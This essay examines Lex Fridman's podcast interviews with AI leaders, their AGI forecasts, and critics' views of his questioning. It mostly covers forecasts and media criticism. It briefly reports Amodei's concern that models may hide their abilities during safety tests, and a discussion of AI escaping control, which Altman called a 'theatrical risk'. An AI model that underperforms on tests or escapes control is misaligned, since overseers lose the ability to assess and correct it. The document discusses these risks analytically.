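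Amodei said he would not be surprised if a model reached ASL-3 in 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. An if-then rule works best when it is clear whether the condition has been met, and at the first important threshold this was unclear.

He didn't think "you can trust these companies" to follow such voluntary policies with nobody watching, though he hoped Anthropic would keep to its own, which its Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to check. He also said it doesn't help if three companies out of five are careful and the other two are not. He wanted a narrow law, because he thought a clumsy one would waste people's time on pointless tests and turn them against regulation for good. He had felt fairly positive about the final version of SB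 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and said he would be worried if nothing had happened by the end of 2025. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans. Congress passed nothing comparable that year.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web mentioned the decision in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), its report on a statement whose organisers criticised the company for it. Anthropic's own reversal supports what Amodei had told Fridman about voluntary plans. His point about the three careful companies is also a reason to think that pausing alone achieves little, though that was equally true when Anthropic made the commitments.

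Amodei has since called for much stronger laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it regulates. Altman and Amodei had both rejected that charge on Fridman's show in 2024.

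### Two answers from Google

Within two months in mid-2025, Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai borrowed the term "artificial jagged intelligence" for systems that make dramatic progress but still can't reliably count the letters in "strawberry". He expected AGI slightly after 2030. He didn't think the definition mattered much, because by 2030 people would be dealing with AI's large-scale consequences whatever they called it.

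Fridman gave his own p(doom) as about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He was still optimistic because he thought people would unite against the danger if it became serious enough. That would require the danger to become obvious enough to alarm people while there is still time to act, and Pichai had just said how hard it is to organise all of humanity around one goal. Fridman agreed with Pichai and added that AI might save civilisation from other threats.

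Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. He set a high standard for AGI, which had to match all the cognitive functions of the brain without the unevenness Pichai described. He proposed testing a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. He would also look for signs of real invention, such as whether a system given everything written before 1900 could come up with relativity, as Einstein did, or whether a system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

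Demis Hassabis thought there was a 50/50 chance that scaling existing methods would be enough to reach AGI without new ideas, and said about half of DeepMind's resources went to developing new ideas. By May 2026 he had told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, partly because he thought the industry had found the right technical path.

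Hassabis also refused to give a p(doom), because a number would suggest precision that nobody has, but he said the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. He thought research on the risks needed perhaps ten times more effort, and he wanted the last steps to AGI to be an international scientific project like CERN. He worried equally about people misusing AI and about AI escaping control, and he knew of no clear way to keep powerful systems from bad actors while leaving them open to everyone else.

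### Huang says AGI is here

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In March 2026, Fridman defined AGI to him as a system that could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman asked whether this was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

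Huang's reason was that Fridman had not said the company must last. An AI agent might make a simple app that a few billion people each paid 50 cents to use, and then go out of business. The arithmetic is right, but Fridman had asked about innovating, finding customers and managing a team, and Huang described only a lucky hit. Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". AGI had therefore not arrived by the first half of Fridman's definition, which was that AI could do Huang's job.

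The remark made headlines without Huang's reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, noted that recent research papers had concluded the opposite and proposed new ways to measure progress. Huang was less excited about the milestone than the headlines suggested. He called intelligence a commodity and spent much more of the conversation telling people not to panic about their jobs. He said the number of radiologists had grown since computers surpassed them at reading scans, because faster scanning let hospitals treat more patients.

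### The forecasts in late 2026

Amodei's most precise forecast concerned SWE-bench, a test that gives a model real programming problems. The best score had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months, and he guessed it would reach 90% in another year, or perhaps sooner. A year later Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard version. His guess was too high, but much closer than a forecast that progress would stall. The test later became less useful as a measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct answers.

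Amodei had told Fridman that an honest score of 90 to 95% would mean models could do a significant share of software engineering by themselves, which they now can. METR, an independent evaluator that had helped Anthropic design the RSP, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

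Amodei's dates for powerful AI are harder to judge, and 2027 has not begun. In mathematics, AI has done work worthy of a great scientist. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But Amodei's definition also requires a system that works alone for days or weeks in most fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, double the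 figure in March. Models also judge research poorly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

Powerful AI has not arrived by Amodei's full definition, and it is further off by Hassabis's stricter one, since the unevenness he wanted to see disappear remains. But Amodei predicted a mild delay, and the trend he was extrapolating has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

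### The guests of 2026

Few of the people responsible for this progress have been on the show in 2026. Fridman released 16 episodes, numbers 489 to 504, between January and 10 November, and none of their titles names the head of a frontier AI lab or an alignment researcher. The closest is Huang, whose company mainly sells chips to the labs.

Three other episodes, numbers 490, 491 and 503, were about AI. Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, who build and teach about language models, were the guests on number 490, Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026*. Its published outline covers more than four hours and has chapters on AGI timelines, China, coding and how AI will make money. It has none on risk or alignment, although Lambert wrote a book on RLHF, the technique Altman had described in 2023 as OpenAI's way of aligning GPT-4. The guest on number 491 was Peter Steinberger, who created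 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became hugely popular early in the year. In the outline in Play Podcasts' *Lex Fridman Podcast*, security concerns take up about nine minutes of a conversation that lasted more than three hours. These outlines show which subjects had their own chapters, but they can leave out much of what people said.

The other guests included a guitar teacher, a game designer, a particle physicist, a historian of the American Civil War and the retired fighter Khabib Nurmagomedov. Fridman also makes far fewer episodes than in 2021, when he made 104, so a ten-month gap now covers fewer episodes. It is not publicly known whether he stopped inviting the heads of the labs or they stopped accepting.

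## How critics and defenders judge the interviews

Journalists have complained since 2023 that Fridman lets guests make false claims, is too friendly with powerful people, and gives executives a way to reach the public without facing reporters. Most of their examples come from his interviews with politicians. Anyone can check whether the same complaints apply to the AI interviews by reading what Fridman asked after each answer.

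### False claims

In January 2023, Nathan J. Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, wrote that Fridman seemed to sincerely want to understand the left but that he left falsehoods unchallenged by staying neutral. Haaretz made the same complaint that July about Fridman's interview with Benjamin Netanyahu. In September 2024, Helen Lewis wrote in The Atlantic that Fridman had let Donald Trump make false claims about an incident at Arlington National Cemetery but had defended the podcaster Joe Rogan.

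Maddy Crowell added more cases in her December 2025 profile for the Columbia Journalism Review. Fridman nodded along when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism. He did the same when Narendra Modi called the RSS, a Hindu-nationalist movement that Crowell holds responsible for mob attacks on minorities, a "sacred organization". He objected when Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, but when Trump changed the word to "Marxist", Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist. The New Yorker spoke to her father and found this to be false.

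All of these speakers were politicians. The closest thing to a complaint about science came from the computational biologist Lior Pachter, who told Business Insider in 2023 that some academics feared Fridman was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation". Pachter described a general worry and did not tie it to any AI interview.

Fridman usually answers critics by saying he is "not a journalist", just someone trying to understand other people. That explains his aim but doesn't help a listener who hears a false claim and has no reason to doubt it. Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine Jacobin and a former guest, gave the Columbia Journalism Review a better defense. He said that letting people talk at length reveals how they see the world, which he considers as valuable as a hostile interview, and that listeners are sophisticated enough not to believe whoever spoke last.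 This defense works for opinions but less well for factual claims, such as how much the CIA spends on journalism, because listeners can't check those by listening carefully.

AI executives mostly offer forecasts and judgments about risk, so fact-checking during the interview would accomplish little. Listeners need Fridman to ask guests how they know what they claim and what would change their minds.

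### Friends and access

In Business Insider in April 2023, Julia Black called the podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite" and portrayed Fridman as playing up his MIT credentials to get access. Some people online have accused him of inventing the MIT post or of being an intelligence asset. The Deep Dive's *Breaking Down The Hate On Lex Fridman* rejects both accusations, since MIT's own directory lists him as a research scientist and nobody has produced credible evidence for the second. It does take seriously the complaint that the label "MIT researcher" lends him authority on subjects far from his research.

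Lewis noted that Fridman had interviewed his friends Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner, and Fridman wrote that he had spent Thanksgiving 2023 at their house. His friendship with Musk matters most for the AI interviews, because Musk's company xAI was competing with OpenAI when Altman came on the podcast in 2024. "Our mutual friend Elon sued OpenAI", Fridman began, and then asked how far Musk had a point and how far he was wrong. The question was fair, and Fridman disclosed the friendship in asking it, but a friend of both men is still in a poor position to press either of them.

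The Verge's Elizabeth Lopatto called Fridman a "softball interviewer" in a December 2023 article about the technology executive Jeff Bezos.

Two of Fridman's MIT colleagues defended him in the Boston Globe in February 2024. Manolis Kellis, an MIT professor, called Fridman a listener who is "not pushing an agenda or trying to seem smart". Frank Wilczek, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, said Fridman was helping people understand science and worked at a "higher intellectual level" than many science journalists. They were praising him for drawing out people who want to explain something. Their praise doesn't account for chief executives, who also have companies to protect.

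### A way round reporters

Ellen Huet reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that technology executives see Fridman's podcast as a friendlier alternative to interviews with traditional journalists. Crowell also made this argument about politicians, asking why leaders would submit to serious questioning if they can polish their image on a podcast and reach more people than a newspaper would.

Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Fridman attracts famous guests by letting them show the sides of themselves they want seen, and that their fame brings him listeners. She called the result "glorified PR", though she thought people could still learn something from it. Victor Pickard, a media professor at the University of Pennsylvania, did not want to stop such podcasts but wondered how anyone could guarantee a certain level of reliable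 information.

Of the three complaints, this one fits the AI executives best, because they have the same incentives as the politicians. But it is hard to prove, and Crowell gives no example of an AI executive who turned reporters down and went to Fridman instead. Amodei told Fridman that he had testified in the Senate on biological risks about a year earlier, so he had not been avoiding tougher questioning. Reporters can also check what executives say on the show, as Kahn did with Huang's claim about AGI.

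Fridman has mostly responded to his critics by describing how the criticism feels. At the end of his July 2025 interview with Hassabis, he said that people were attacking him online from all sides and lying about him, and that some days had been hard on him mentally. In 2026, according to The Deep Dive, he posted that he gets attacked after his "world leader convos", that he is "a flawed human", and that he would do better. Musk replied with a heart. The post was close to an apology, but Fridman didn't identify a mistake or withdraw any claim in it.

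Fridman also said that he sometimes does more than 100 hours of research for a conversation and deliberately avoids sounding combative in it. But research helps listeners only if it shows in the questions, and the post was about presidents and prime ministers rather than AI leaders.

### What he asked next

When Yudkowsky argued in 2023 against publishing GPT-4, Fridman objected that other people would do it anyway. He then asked Yudkowsky to make the best case for openness. Fridman suggested that GPT-4 was probably well short of AGI, so researchers could use it to study alignment while it was still too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky refused to make the case because he dislikes "steelmanning", or putting an opponent's argument in its strongest form, and would rather hear the argument as the opponent makes it. The two then discussed steelmanning and how willing Yudkowsky was to be wrong.

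Both of Fridman's questions were good, but he presented his best argument as an exercise, and a guest who declines the exercise doesn't have to answer the argument. Yudkowsky wanted much more money to go to interpretability. Fridman could have asked him more directly how outsiders were supposed to do that work, since they can't look inside a model if the company won't give them its weights.

Fridman often asks guests to argue against their own views. He asked Altman to make Yudkowsky's case, which led Altman to admit that AI might kill everyone. He later asked Yampolskiy to make LeCun's case, but Yampolskiy couldn't. This is a polite way to bring in the other side, though its success depends almost entirely on the guest.

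In a 2024 interview, Fridman told Altman that whoever builds AGI first will have a lot of power, and bluntly asked whether he trusted himself with it. Altman never quite answered. He conceded that the board's power to fire him hadn't worked in practice, then said he could "completely defend the specifics". The obvious next step was to ask him to do so, but Fridman thanked him and called the answer "really powerful". Fridman did remark that people can manipulate the masses into overriding a board, but he immediately offered a kinder reading, in which the public keeps a board from becoming too powerful. Altman agreed that a balance of power is good.

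Earlier in the episode, Fridman and Altman had spent about 20 minutes on Altman's firing. Fridman asked whether the board had too much power and what was wrong with its old membership. He mentioned that many people had criticised the addition of Larry Summers, then asked how the board was selected. He also asked about Altman's sleep. He did not ask about the board's public explanation that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, though that seems like the main thing to ask a man who might control AGI.

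Fridman then asked whether Altman was afraid of losing control of the AI itself. He followed up by asking why this wasn't Altman's top worry and whether an AI could easily escape its box. Altman dismissed the escape as a "theatrical risk". Fridman next asked whether Altman's shift key was broken, since Altman tweets without capital letters. They spent about a minute and a half on losing control of AGI and more than three and a half minutes on capital letters. A year earlier, Altman had told Fridman that he was very afraid of a fast takeoff, and Fridman could have asked what had changed.

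Fridman did better with Amodei on AI Safety Levels (ASL). He asked when models would reach ASL-3 and ASL-4, and then how hard it would be to respond once they did. In answering the second question, Amodei raised his worry about models that hide their abilities during tests. Fridman said he hoped such models would not have access to the interpretability techniques used to catch them, and Amodei then talked about keeping those techniques out of training. Fridman's technical background helped him understand the answer well enough to see the next problem.

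Fridman was less curious about the company. Amodei gave no date for ASL-4, and Fridman didn't ask again. Amodei said Anthropic would not define ASL-4 until it had reached ASL-3, and that it might revise the policy several times a year. The company therefore writes each rule shortly before it applies, and can change it afterwards. Fridman could have asked what would stop Anthropic from loosening the policy under pressure. The question was natural in November 2024, and not asking it looks like a bigger omission now that Anthropic has dropped its commitments to pause.

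Fridman asked Amodei for the pros and cons of SB 1047, an AI regulation bill, and Amodei talked for nearly nine minutes. He said Anthropic had suggested changes to the bill and some were adopted. He also said other AI companies had reportedly broken promises about safety, and some of the bill's opponents had made "intellectually dishonest arguments". Fridman did not ask which changes, which companies or which opponents. He repeated Amodei's word "surgical" approvingly and moved on to OpenAI's history.

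In these three conversations, Fridman readily follows up on ideas, asking how a safeguard works or whether the guest could be wrong, but he seldom asks executives to account for their decisions. This supports the critics, but only on a narrower charge than the word "softball" suggests.

### What people worried about AI made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz writes detailed commentary on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously. In *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman* (2024), he said Fridman had asked harder questions than expected and had got many genuine answers. Mowshowitz saw Fridman's task as getting the best interviews he can "while still getting interviews", and he thought this one might be close to the limit of what is possible for Fridman.

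He thought Altman was dismissing the danger by calling loss of control "theatrical", and found this "strategically hostile". He didn't blame Fridman for not challenging the remark.

Two commenters on the LessWrong copy of *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman* disagreed about Fridman's questions. One wrote that he "really asked all the right questions". The other, who had only skipped through the interview, thought the easy questions about the board had helped Altman present his side as settled fact. LessWrong is a forum where people have argued about alignment for years, so its commenters are informed, but they are not a panel of researchers.

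The same forum's discussion of the Yudkowsky interview, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, contains almost the opposite complaint from the one journalists make. One reader thought Fridman interrupted Yudkowsky's line of thought too much, and advised Yudkowsky to deal quickly with any off-topic point and return to his argument before Fridman could derail it with follow-ups. Another recalled Yudkowsky repeatedly trying to get Fridman back to the thought experiment about a fast mind in a box, and thought Yudkowsky should have let it go at some point. If they are right, Fridman asked enough follow-ups in that episode but chose them poorly.

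### The clip that opens the Amodei episode

Fridman also shapes what listeners hear through editing. When he asked Amodei to estimate when powerful AI would arrive, Amodei predicted that whoever made the clips would crop out his doubts and keep the dates. "Have fun with it", Fridman said. The full answer takes a little over two and a half minutes, and the episode's opening clip begins with part of it. The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript includes both passages, so readers can compare them to see what the editor kept.

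| What Amodei said, in order | In the opening clip? |
|---|---|
| He is "not at all confident" about the timing | No |
| People will repeat the dates without his caveats | No |
| Models went from high-school to undergraduate level and are starting to reach PhD level | Yes |
| The method is "totally unscientific" | No |
| Eyeballing the rate suggests 2026 or 2027 | Yes |
| A shortage of data, computing clusters or chips could derail it | No |
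| He doesn't fully believe the straight-line extrapolation | No |
| A mild delay is most likely | No |
| It might still not happen in 100 years, but the reasons to expect that are running out | Yes |
| He doesn't want to present this as a scientific prediction | No |

The clip keeps the caveat about 100 years but cuts the outcome Amodei thought most likely, leaving listeners with two extremes, 2026 or 2027 and a century. The caveat also balances the forecast less than it seems to, because Amodei next says that such delays are becoming harder to believe in.

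The 2024 Altman episode has a smaller example. Altman said that the road to AGI "should be a giant power struggle", then corrected himself with "Well, not should", meaning only that he expected one. The episode's opening clip leaves out the correction. It then cuts to Fridman asking whether Altman trusts himself with so much power, and ends before Altman answers.

Film trailers routinely make cuts like those in Fridman's clip, and he publishes the full conversation right after it, with a transcript that lets anyone find what was cut. But the speaker whose remark lost its caveats had warned him about this on tape, and keeping "I'm not at all confident" would have added about two seconds.

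After Amodei's forecast, Fridman didn't ask how long a mild delay might be, or what Amodei would expect to see by the end of 2025 if the trend was holding. He turned to biology, asking a question Claude had suggested about a typical day for a biologist working with AGI.

### A more technical interviewer

Dwarkesh Patel, whose Dwarkesh Podcast covers AI research in more depth than Fridman's, interviewed Yudkowsky the same spring Fridman did. In his episode notes, Patel says he spent four hours trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone, while Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. He directs impatient listeners to nearly 70 minutes in which they debate the main reasons he still thought doom was unlikely.

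Fridman asked Yudkowsky to make the other side's case, whereas Patel made it himself and let Yudkowsky attack it. Yudkowsky therefore could not avoid the argument by objecting to steelmanning. Patel was also quick to ask what a proposal would achieve. When they discussed a halt to AI development, he pointed out that there were millions of AI chips around the world, that the people willing to stop might be the most responsible, and that a pause of six months or a year needed a plan for what came next. Yudkowsky conceded that alignment would not be solved in a few years, and fell back on his hope of making humans more intelligent.

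This is one guest, and Patel was advertising his own show. But Mowshowitz made the same comparison when he wrote that two hours of Altman with Patel would have been "far more juicy". He accepted the Fridman interview because Altman is friends with Fridman, was willing to talk to him, and would probably do it again.

That bargain only makes sense if harder questions would keep the executives away. They didn't keep Amodei away from Patel's podcast, where he appeared in August 2023, more than a year before he talked to Fridman.
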